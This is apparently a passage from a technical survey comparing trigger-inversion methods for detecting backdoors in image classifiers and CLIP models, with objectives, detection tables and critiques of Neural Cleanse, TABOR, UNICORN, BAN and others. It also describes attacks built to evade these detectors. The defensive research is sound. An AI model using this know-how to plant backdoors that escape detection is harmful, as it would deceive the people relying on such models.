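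average over clean images x of ℓ(c((1 − v) ⊙ a(x) + v ⊙ t), y), where t is the average of v ⊙ a(x′)

This is the Neural Cleanse stamp applied to features, with t in place of the colour pattern. The search must also keep within three limits:

- The mean squared difference between x′ and x is at most 0.15.
- The standard deviation of v ⊙ a(x′) across images is at most 0.25.
- The feature mask v covers at most 5% of the features.

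In the example, v is (0, 1), t is (0, 5), and the standard deviation is zero. The second limit is the new idea. It requires the change to have a consistent effect inside the network but doesn't restrict its shape in the image. The objective keeps the classification loss from Neural Cleanse and a limit on mask size, though that limit now applies to features. It drops the pixel mask and colour pattern.

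FeatureRE flags a class if replacing the masked features with t causes more than 80% of images to be classified as that class. The check combines features from clean images with t, so it doesn't require the altered images themselves to be classified as the target class. A scan could therefore find the backdoor even if T is a poor copy of the trigger.

On CIFAR-10, with 20 backdoored and 20 clean models for each attack, FeatureRE's detection accuracy was 98% for BadNets patches, 93% for filters, 93% for WaNet and 95% for an input-aware attack, in which each image gets a different trigger. TABOR's accuracy on the same four attacks was 93%, 55%, 50% and 50%, respectively. The comparison did not include Neural Cleanse.

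An attacker can target the assumption directly. When Wang, Mei and colleagues trained models with a loss that tied the backdoor features to the rest of the picture, FeatureRE's accuracy fell to 65%. The attack also lowered the models' accuracy on clean images from 94.3% to 87.4%, which a user who knows what accuracy to expect might notice.

### UNICORN: a mask in a learned space

Wang, Mei and colleagues (2023), in *UNICORN*, kept the pixel-style mask and pattern but apply them after transforming the image:

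x′ = Q((1 − M) ⊙ P(x) + M ⊙ Δ)

P is a neural network that converts the image into another representation, and Q is one that converts it back. In a suitable representation, a filter or warp might amount to overwriting a few values. The objective is

average of ℓ(f(x′), y) + w₁ · ‖Q(P(x)) − x‖ + w₂ · ‖M‖ − w₃ · SSIM(x′, x) + w₄ · [ℓ(c(v ⊙ a(x′) + (1 − v) ⊙ a(z)), y) + ‖v‖]

The w₁ term makes Q undo P on clean images. SSIM, the structural similarity index, is 1 for identical images, so the w₃ term keeps the altered image close to the original. The last term combines the masked features from a triggered image with the remaining features from another clean image z. If the result is still classified as y, the masked features are enough to activate the backdoor.

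This objective keeps all the terms of Neural Cleanse, and it reduces to the original if P and Q leave images unchanged and w₃ and w₄ are zero. But the size penalty no longer limits the area of the trigger in the image. UNICORN restricts M to 10% of the transformed representation, and P determines what that 10% contains. Q only has to undo P on clean images, so it can change the whole picture when the pattern is present. It is mainly the similarity term that keeps the change small. In *UNICORN*'s example without that term, the main contents of the picture became hard to recognize.

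The next table shows how often restored triggers worked on new CIFAR-10 images. BppAttack reduces the number of colour levels in an image, a change too slight for people to notice easily.

| True trigger | Neural Cleanse | TABOR | TopoTrigger | UNICORN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured patch | 92.4% | 94.6% | 92.5% | 99.6% |
| Faint image blended over the picture | 90.8% | 90.3% | 91.7% | 99.7% |
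| Kelvin filter | 67.5% | 65.0% | 67.2% | 94.6% |
| WaNet warp | 61.9% | 64.9% | 62.1% | 99.95% |
| BppAttack | 55.8% | 49.0% | 60.2% | 99.3% |

The three older methods do nearly as well on the faint blended image as on the patch, even though the size penalty and TopoTrigger's penalty on spread both discourage a mask that covers the whole input image. Part of a fixed trigger image is apparently enough to activate the backdoor. The three methods do worse on filters, warps and reduced colours, where the change at each pixel depends on the input image.

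Removing the feature term in another network lowered UNICORN's average success from 94% to about 65%. Dropping the term can't raise the lowest possible classification loss, so the term may help by making the solution with that loss easier to find, or by preventing a solution that works only on the few images used in the search (ten per class).

The success rates also don't measure how closely a restored trigger resembles the planted one. In one example, UNICORN restored a yellow patch in the correct corner, but Wang and colleagues point out that restored triggers may differ from the planted ones because a backdoored model also responds to similar patterns. They found that this response is less precise for whole-image triggers than for patches and other pixel patterns.

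### When a feature method misses a white square

A more general objective can be worse at the original task. *BAN* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested these methods on 20 clean CIFAR-10 models and 20 backdoored ones for each attack. The table gives the number flagged as backdoored. It includes BTI-DBF, another 2024 method, both in its original form and with a penalty added in *BAN*.

| Models | Neural Cleanse | FeatureRE | UNICORN | BTI-DBF | BTI-DBF with penalty | BAN |
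|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0 | 2 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| BadNets patch | 20 | 14 | 18 | 5 | 18 | 20 |
| Faint blended image | 20 | 20 | 19 | 0 | 20 | 18 |
| WaNet warp | 11 | 15 | 20 | 7 | 18 | 20 |
| Input-aware trigger | 0 | 15 | 11 | 19 | 20 | 20 |
| BppAttack | 0 | 12 | 17 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

Neural Cleanse found every BadNets patch and every blended image without a false alarm. UNICORN flagged 6 of the 20 clean models, so its high success rates on backdoored models evidently don't guarantee that it recognizes clean ones. Oddly, the original BTI-DBF found every BppAttack model but only 5 of the 20 models with plain patches.

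BTI-DBF doesn't search for a trigger one class at a time. It first tries to separate the features that the model needs for correct predictions from the ones that a backdoor might use. With yₓ as the true class of x, it looks for the feature mask v that minimizes

average over clean images x of [ℓ(c(a(x) ⊙ v), yₓ) − ℓ(c(a(x) ⊙ (1 − v)), yₓ)]

Class subspace orthogonalization uses the same formula on one class at a time. BTI-DBF then trains a network T that alters images, x′ = T(x), to minimize

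distance between v ⊙ a(x′) and v ⊙ a(x) − distance between (1 − v) ⊙ a(x′) and (1 − v) ⊙ a(x)

T thus preserves the benign features and changes the others as much as possible. Neither step uses Neural Cleanse's target-class loss, pixel mask, pattern or size penalty.

Xu and colleagues blame the first step, which doesn't prevent v from becoming 1 almost everywhere. For a BadNets model they examined, the mask summed to 8,054 out of a possible 8,192, marking nearly all features as benign and leaving almost none for T to change.

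A full mask can score well because the formula favors a high second loss. If v is 1 everywhere, the second loss applies to an empty set of features. Without evidence, a ten-class model gives each class a probability of roughly one tenth, for a loss of about 2.3. The second loss was 2.17 for the BadNets model, close to what an empty set would give. It reached 2.78 for BppAttack, whose features are strong enough to make the model confidently predict the wrong class.

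This can't be the whole explanation, because BTI-DBF detected 19 of the 20 models backdoored with the input-aware attack, even though the mask summed to 7,895 and the second loss was only 2.25.

The remedy is to add λ · ‖v‖₁, the Neural Cleanse size penalty applied to features, to the first step. This lowered the mask sum for the BadNets model to 2,259 and raised the number of BadNets models detected from 5 to 18. However, the second loss fell to 0.26, so the model could still classify the image correctly from the features outside the mask. The penalty therefore didn't separate benign and backdoor features very well. It may help mainly because T can now change nearly three quarters of the features.

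BAN, a detector by Xu and colleagues, uses the same penalized mask but replaces the trigger search with small changes to the network. It multiplies each neuron's weights and bias by factors close to 1, chosen to cause as many errors on clean images as possible. The errors spread over many classes in a clean model but tend to collect in the target class in a backdoored one, because the backdoor provides a shortcut to that class. BAN then keeps only the features outside v, which strengthens the effect, and flags the model if the predictions concentrate on one class.

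BAN detected all 20 BadNets models and all 60 models with WaNet, input-aware or BppAttack triggers. It doesn't reconstruct a trigger pattern, so trigger fidelity doesn't apply, and users can't inspect the trigger or stamp it on images for retraining.

### SmoothInv: changing the classifier instead

Sun and Kolter went the other way and made the objective simpler. Their method, SmoothInv, drops the mask and the size penalty and searches for a change p to a single clean image. It minimizes

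−log G(x + p)ᵧ, with ‖p‖₂ ≤ ε

G is a smoothed version of the classifier that averages the model's predicted probabilities over 40 copies of the image, each with different random noise. G(x + p)ᵧ is the average for class y. The gradients of an ordinary classifier often produce patterns that look like noise. A pattern that works only on exact pixel values stops working when the noise changes them, so smoothing favours stronger, more visible features. The objective keeps only the classification loss from Neural Cleanse, and ε is a fixed limit on the total change.

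The method did much better than the baseline described earlier, which runs the same search without smoothing. On the TrojAI polygon, success on other images rose from 36% to 88%, and on the coloured square from 54% to 88%. On the nine-pixel and single-pixel triggers it rose from about 85% to over 99%. Sun and Kolter tried eight settings for each starting image and counted the best result.

Even with smoothing, SmoothInv needs a guess at the trigger's size. The true polygon changes an image by 47.5 on average in the L2 norm, but the search allowed at most 10, so SmoothInv could only return a smaller or fainter version. The single white pixel changes an image by only about 1, so even the smallest limit, 5, was far too loose.

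The restored trigger for the coloured square worked more often than the attacker's own, which succeeded on only 54% of images. However, it consisted of small separate patches in the square's colours, and their positions varied from image to image. A search that maximizes success can produce a different pattern from the attacker's if that pattern works better.

Sun and Kolter report that SmoothInv doesn't work for warps and filters, and suspect the L2 limit is the cause. SmoothInv's use of a single image may be another obstacle. Some perturbation p reproduces the warp of that image exactly, but it follows that image's edges, so it won't reproduce the warp on other images.

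### Two objectives for CLIP

CLIP assigns an image to the text description with the most similar embedding, the list of numbers that represents an image or text inside the model. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *InverTune*, first identify the likely target by applying one adversarial change to many images and checking which class gains the most predictions. In a model with "mushroom" as the target, that class rose by 97 percentage points. They then search for a trigger with the usual mask and pattern, minimizing

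5 · ℓ(f(x′), y) + 0.5 · ‖e(x′) − e(x)‖₂ + (1 − SSIM(x′, x)) + 0.01 · ‖M‖₁

Here e(x) is the image's embedding, scaled to length 1. The first part is the cross-entropy over the text descriptions, so the objective still includes all of Neural Cleanse's. The second part keeps the embedding from moving further than necessary. Sun and colleagues added it after finding that triggered images form a cluster separate from real images of the target class.

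They also varied the weight on the mask norm, which gives unusually direct evidence of the size penalty's effect. The table shows the success rate of the restored trigger. SIG is a faint wave of light and dark stripes over the whole image.

| True trigger | Weight 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 81.7% | 83.7% | 48.8% | 43.3% |
| Faint blended image | 94.0% | 90.2% | 20.0% | 10.0% |
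| SIG | 80.1% | 76.4% | 12.4% | 0.05% |
| WaNet warp | 92.4% | 90.8% | 30.1% | 20.0% |

A heavier penalty lowers the success rate of every search, but much more when the trigger covers the whole image. Neural Cleanse would avoid success rates this low by lowering λ until the trigger worked again, but this would produce a larger mask, which its outlier test would not flag.

Sun and colleagues use the restored trigger to repair the model and say that it doesn't need to replicate the real one. Against BadCLIP, an attack designed for CLIP, retraining with the restored trigger reduced attack success from 98.4% to 0.5%. Retraining with the adversarial change from the first step instead left it at 54.3%. The restored trigger therefore had more in common with the backdoor than an arbitrary pattern that fools the model did.

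*CLIP-Inspector* (2026) deals with backdoors in a small network that adjusts CLIP's text prompts for each image. (One of the attacks it tests is also called BadCLIP, but it's a different attack.) The method drops the mask and looks for one change δ to add to every image, with no colour value moving by more than 4 levels out of 255. If s_k(x) is the similarity between image x and the text for class k, it minimizes

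−average of [s_y(x + δ) − max over k ≠ y of s_k(x + δ)]

This margin loss compares the tested class's score with the highest score among the other classes. The gradient of cross-entropy shrinks as the tested class's probability approaches 1, but the margin's gradient with respect to the two scores stays constant, so the search continues to strengthen a trigger that already works. The objective shares only a general aim with Neural Cleanse, which is to move clean images into class y, and keeps none of its specific terms.

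Neural Cleanse compares the trigger sizes needed to reach the same success rate for every class, whereas CLIP-Inspector gives every class the same limit on trigger size and looks for one with unusually high success and low loss. This suits faint triggers, since a backdoored class should be easy to reach within the limit and the others should not.

CLIP-Inspector classified 47 of 50 models correctly and had an AUC of 0.973, compared with 0.495 for Neural Cleanse and 0.687 for Pixel Backdoor (the method of Tao, Shen and colleagues, called DualTanh in earlier sections). The limit of 4 levels helped, because the BadCLIP attack in these tests used the same limit. The default threshold looks fragile. It flags a model if the highest of 50 class scores is at least two standard deviations above the mean, which would happen in about two thirds of clean models if the scores were independent and normally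 distributed. *CLIP-Inspector* suggests setting the threshold from labelled models if the user has some.

The tests included warps, blended images and BadCLIP's faint noise. A fixed change of at most 4 levels can't reproduce a warp, so when the scan detects a backdoor triggered by a warp, it must have found another pattern that activates it.

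## Comparisons on shared models (2020 to 2026)

TABOR did far better than Neural Cleanse in tests by Guo and colleagues. Most later comparisons come from researchers with a rival detector, but two groups with no stake in either method have also tested TABOR. One found that it performed about as well as Neural Cleanse, and the other found that its restored triggers did little to help people recognize the planted ones.

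### Eight attacks on CIFAR-10 models

In *TrojanZoo*, Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) built a library of attacks and defences and ran them against each other under the same conditions. Their main tests of trigger inversion use ten CIFAR-10 ResNet18 networks for each of eight attacks. The true trigger is an opaque 3 × 3 pixel patch. The table gives the average anomaly index of the true target class, again with a threshold of 2.

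| Attack | What the attacker does | Neural Cleanse | TABOR | ABS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Stamps a fixed patch | 3.08 | 3.26 | 3.02 |
| Trojan Attack | Designs the patch to excite chosen neurons | 2.69 | 2.49 | 4.16 |
| Reflection Backdoor | Uses the reflection of another image as the pattern | 2.48 | 2.32 | 4.10 |
| Targeted Backdoor | Puts the patch in a random position | 2.44 | 2.15 | 15.55 |
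| Latent Backdoor | Makes the internal features of triggered images match the target class | 2.12 | 2.01 | 2.88 |
| Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor | Adds a small module that recognizes the trigger | 0.04 | 0.89 | none |
| Adversarial Backdoor Embedding | Hides the difference between clean and triggered features | 2.67 | 2.44 | 8.45 |
| Input-Model Co-optimization (IMC) | Optimizes the trigger and the model together | 1.66 | 1.89 | 3.15 |

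TABOR's published advantage over Neural Cleanse does not appear in these results. Both methods have an average anomaly index above 2 for the same six attacks and below 2 for the other two. TABOR has the higher index for three attacks, but two of those are the attacks that neither method detects.

The third is BadNets, the attack Guo and colleagues used in their experiments. TABOR leads on BadNets by 0.18, but the index's standard deviation across models is 0.65 for Neural Cleanse and 0.77 for TABOR. With ten models, a lead that small could easily be chance. If one treats the two sets of results as independent samples, the gap exceeds two standard errors only for IMC and the Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor.

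TABOR's higher index for the Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor may not be a step towards detection. The index measures distance from the median in either direction, and TABOR's mask for this attack has a norm of 43, by far its largest. The target class could therefore stand out slightly because it needs a large mask. Trigger inversion has little signal to exploit here, because the added module responds only to a precise copy of the trigger and the original network is unchanged.

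The averages also make detection look more reliable than it is. TABOR's mean index for the Latent Backdoor is 2.01 with a standard deviation of 0.63, so it probably missed about half of those ten models. Pang and colleagues give no indices for clean models, although their table's caption mentions them, so the comparison doesn't show whether TABOR raises fewer false alarms.

### Which version of TABOR

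Pang and colleagues used the same six weights as trojanvision, their project's software library, so they tested TABOR-2019 without R3. Their description of TABOR doesn't mention the pruning step of TABOR-2020.

The Neural Cleanse baseline looks faithful, since its default settings in trojanvision match those of the original schedule for the size weight.

The TABOR implementation may also be closer to Neural Cleanse than Guo and colleagues' implementation is. For seven of the eight attacks, the norms of the two methods' masks are within 15% of each other, although TABOR's masks should be much larger because its starting weight on mask size is 10⁻⁶, compared with 10⁻³ for Neural Cleanse. At these weights, a solid 3 × 3 patch would add 0.009 to the Neural Cleanse objective and only 0.000012 to TABOR's.

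The masks are probably small because the library keeps the Neural Cleanse size penalty and adds TABOR's terms to it. Pang and colleagues describe TABOR as Neural Cleanse with a new regularizer. If the library does this, R1 and R2 are too small to matter, and the comparison mainly tests R4, which has a weight of 0.01. TABOR's rule for raising all six weights together is a less likely cause, because R4 would then have dominated the search.

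Detection depends as much on the anomaly score as on the objective. Pang and colleagues define the anomaly index for all these methods using a score such as the size of the smallest effective perturbation, and they give the same detection principle for TABOR as for Neural Cleanse, so they probably scored TABOR with the mask norm rather than Guo and colleagues' logarithmic score.

If so, they ran roughly the combination that Guo and colleagues left out, which is TABOR's triggers with the old score. In the 2020 experiments with NC++, most of the extra detections came from the new score, so a tie is roughly what to expect without it. The result suggests that Guo and colleagues' penalties alone add little on small patches, but it doesn't refute their detection figures. The nine pixels here cover less than 1% of the image, and results could differ for large triggers.

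### Overlap with the true trigger

Pang and colleagues measure trigger fidelity with the Jaccard index, the number of pixels in both the restored and true masks divided by the number in at least one of them. For binary masks, a Jaccard index J corresponds to an F1 of 2J / (1 + J), so a Jaccard index of 0.55 corresponds to an F1 of 0.71, and 0.70 to 0.82. The true mask always has a norm of 9.

| Attack | Mask norm, Neural Cleanse | Mask norm, TABOR | Jaccard, Neural Cleanse | Jaccard, TABOR |
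|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 4.98 | 5.63 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| Trojan Attack | 4.65 | 4.47 | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| Reflection Backdoor | 2.64 | 3.03 | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| Targeted Backdoor | 3.53 | 3.67 | undefined | undefined |
| Latent Backdoor | 7.52 | 7.65 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor | 35.16 | 43.37 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Adversarial Backdoor Embedding | 5.84 | 5.65 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| IMC | 8.63 | 8.69 | 0.13 | 0.13 |

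TABOR's reconstructed trigger overlaps the true trigger better than Neural Cleanse's for BadNets, worse for two attacks and equally well for the other four. The average overlap over the seven attacks is 0.41 for Neural Cleanse and 0.37 for TABOR.

The differences are even smaller than they look. The paper defines the restored trigger as every pixel with a non-zero mask value. A mask computed with tanh has no value of exactly zero, so the Jaccard index would be 9 / 1,024, under 0.01, for every model. Pang and colleagues must have applied some cutoff.

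Pang and colleagues probably kept only the eight strongest pixels of each mask. Every value in the table equals k / (17 − k) for a whole number k, after rounding, which is the Jaccard index when k of eight restored pixels lie on a nine-pixel trigger. An average over ten models would rarely match these values exactly, so each figure may describe a single typical model.

On this reading, TABOR leads by one pixel for BadNets, with seven of eight on the trigger instead of six. It trails by two pixels for the Trojan Attack and one for the Reflection Backdoor. The measure would also miss much of what TABOR was meant to fix. If every mask is cut to eight pixels before scoring, the comparison excludes surplus pixels around the trigger and any faint pattern spread over the rest of the image.

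The norm of a mask is a poor measure of how well it overlaps the trigger. For IMC, both methods return masks with nearly the right norm, but apparently only two of the eight strongest pixels lie on the trigger. For the Reflection Backdoor, the Neural Cleanse mask has less than a third of the right norm, but all eight of its strongest pixels lie on the trigger.

ABS gives the clearest evidence that a method can be better at detecting backdoors but worse at restoring their triggers. It has a higher anomaly index than Neural Cleanse for six of the seven attacks on which both ran. But its restored triggers overlap the true ones less than Neural Cleanse's do for BadNets, the Trojan Attack, the Reflection Backdoor and Adversarial Backdoor Embedding. Pang and colleagues suggest this is because ABS reconstructs a trigger from the single most abnormal neuron, while the backdoor may be spread over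 several. ABS does better than both other methods on the Latent Backdoor and IMC, where they think few neurons carry the trigger.

TABOR took 4,200 seconds per model and Neural Cleanse took 1,800, which agrees with Guo and colleagues' own estimate that TABOR takes two to three times as long.

An attack experiment in *TrojanZoo* is also relevant to the smoothness and topological penalties. Pang and colleagues replaced the 3 × 3 patch with nine pixels in random positions. The success rate of BadNets rose from 72.4% to 97.6%, and that of the Trojan Attack from 91.5% to 98.5%. (The square did so poorly because the triggers were mostly transparent.) The success rates of two stronger attacks fell by a few points. Scattering the trigger can therefore help an attacker, although they don't report how the scans performed on scattered triggers.

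### Other evidence on TABOR and Neural Cleanse

Developers of competing methods have reported similar results. TABOR did better than Neural Cleanse on two of the five kinds of trigger that Wang and colleagues tested in *UNICORN*, and on three of the six collections of models that Hu and colleagues used to test TopoTrigger.

TABOR leads in eight of the 19 comparisons, including three of the eight in *TrojanZoo*. The measures differ too much for a formal test, and some of the implementations may not match the original. A large and general advantage should still be visible despite these problems, but there is little sign of one.

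### Whether people can recognize the trigger

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, tested likeness differently, by showing people a restored trigger and asking them to pick the planted one from eight options.

They worked with an ImageNet classifier with the ResNet50 architecture and planted 12 backdoors in three groups:

- Four patches, such as a clownfish or a green star. Each was 64 × 64 pixels, about 8% of the image, and appeared in a random place with altered colours, added noise and blurred edges. They worked on 92% to 98% of images.
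- Four styles, such as jaguar fur or wood grain, applied to the whole image. They worked on 82% to 100%.
- Four ordinary objects. For instance, the model learned to label photographs that happened to contain a fork as cicadas. These worked on 31% to 43%.

Casper and colleagues first reproduced TABOR's original results on small triggers, then tuned its settings for their own triggers. For style triggers, they used a uniform mask and relaxed the penalties so that the trigger could cover the whole image. They ran TABOR 100 times for each backdoor and kept the ten results with the lowest loss.

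A hundred people then saw TABOR's results and answered one question for each backdoor. Separate groups of a hundred did the same for each of eight other methods that synthesize images to explain a network's behaviour. Random guesses would be correct 12.5% of the time.

TABOR was among the worst performers, and Casper and colleagues found no compelling evidence that it worked. The best methods did clearly better, but none led people to the right answer more than half the time. No method succeeded on the style triggers.

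A restored trigger can do well on this test and badly on mask F1, or the reverse. Suppose the true trigger is a clownfish in the bottom right corner. A restored trigger that covers exactly the right pixels but has random colours gets an F1 of 1, though few people would recognize a clownfish in it. Everyone would recognize a perfect clownfish in the top left corner, but its F1 is 0 because its mask doesn't overlap the true one.

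F1 also requires a true position, which the patches here don't have because the backdoor works wherever they appear. The Jaccard index in *TrojanZoo* is undefined for the Targeted Backdoor for the same reason. A style has no outline, so a mask can't represent the difference between jaguar fur and wood grain.

A different weakness of the survey is that its score depends on the wrong options as well as on the restored trigger. It measures whether a picture resembles the right option more than the other seven, so an orange smear might be enough to identify the clownfish if no other option is orange.

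TABOR's failure here is broadly consistent with its published results. The patches are no larger than triggers on which Guo and colleagues reported success, but they are detailed pictures. In that respect they are more like the Firefox logos that TABOR restored poorly on ImageNet than like the black squares.

Recovering a trigger is even harder when its position is random. TABOR's mask is fixed in place, so a clownfish in one spot is only one of many solutions. A search that combines parts of several solutions may return a pattern that activates the backdoor without looking like a fish.

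The triggers planted in this experiment also conflict with the aim of TABOR's penalties, because they are real objects and Guo and colleagues wanted to exclude patterns made of real object features. Two of the best methods search only among pictures that an image generator can produce. This steers them towards recognizable objects, which would hinder them if the trigger were a white square.

The comparison isn't entirely neutral, because Casper had earlier helped to develop one of the best methods, and two of the others are new in the same paper. Casper and colleagues didn't test Neural Cleanse, which they describe as an unregularized predecessor of TABOR even though it has a size penalty. The survey shows that TABOR's output was hard to recognize, but without that test it can't show whether TABOR's additional penalties made recognition easier or harder.

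### TrojAI and the limits of competition scores

The TrojAI programme tested complete detectors on models that the competing teams couldn't see. Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitive rounds, especially in later phases as the models grew. The main alternative was weight analysis, which checks a model's parameters for statistical irregularities without running the model on images.

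One weight-based method sums the final-layer weights for each class and tests whether one sum is an outlier, without searching for a trigger or mask. A backdoor that works on every image tends to leave unusually many positive weights in the row for its target class, because a much wider range of features must lead to that class than to the others. Detecting such a backdoor may therefore not require reconstructing its trigger.

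However, weight analysis does not recover a trigger. Reese and colleagues consider this a weakness because a probability that a model has a backdoor is hard to check, whereas users can test a restored trigger by stamping it on images. Weight analysis also needs a varied collection of clean and backdoored models for training, and it becomes much less effective on large networks.

Among inversion methods, Reese and colleagues distinguish three families by where the search applies its constraints:

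| Family | What the search changes or constrains | Stated limit |
|---|---|---|
| Input-based | The pixels of clean images | Can return incomplete or inaccurate triggers when the true one is complex or depends on high-level features |
| Neuron-based | Selected neurons, then an input that activates them | Takes a lot of computation on large networks |
| Representation-based | The network's internal features, as in FeatureRE | May not carry over well between architectures |

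Neural Cleanse and TABOR belong to the first family, as does TopoTrigger, the programme's main example of a new loss for image classifiers. Penalties on size, smoothness and connectedness don't remove the family's basic limit, because they only affect which pattern of pixels the search favours.

TIJO is an example of how much changing the search space can improve detection. It looks for backdoors in models that answer questions about images, where the trigger has one part in the image and another in the text and works only if both are present. TIJO searches for the visual part in the features that an object detector passes to the rest of the model, instead of in the pixels. Reese and colleagues, who developed TIJO, report that searching these features jointly with the text raised the AUC from 0.6 to 0.92. Because they tested their own method, and on models that aren't plain image classifiers,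 this result can't be compared directly with results for TABOR or TopoTrigger.

Competition scores can't isolate the effect of a penalty, because each score measures a complete system. Entries may differ in their objective, their method of choosing which classes to search, the number of searches they run and their rule for turning the results into a verdict. In the TopoTrigger experiments, the trained network added far more to the AUC than the topological loss did, so an entry with a worse penalty could easily score higher.

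Comparing one entry's scores across rounds doesn't isolate the effect of its penalty either, because the models and triggers changed between rounds. A higher score may only mean that the new triggers suited the method. To measure the penalty's effect on the hidden models, the organizers would have to run the same entry with and without the penalty, keeping the classifier's training and every other setting the same.
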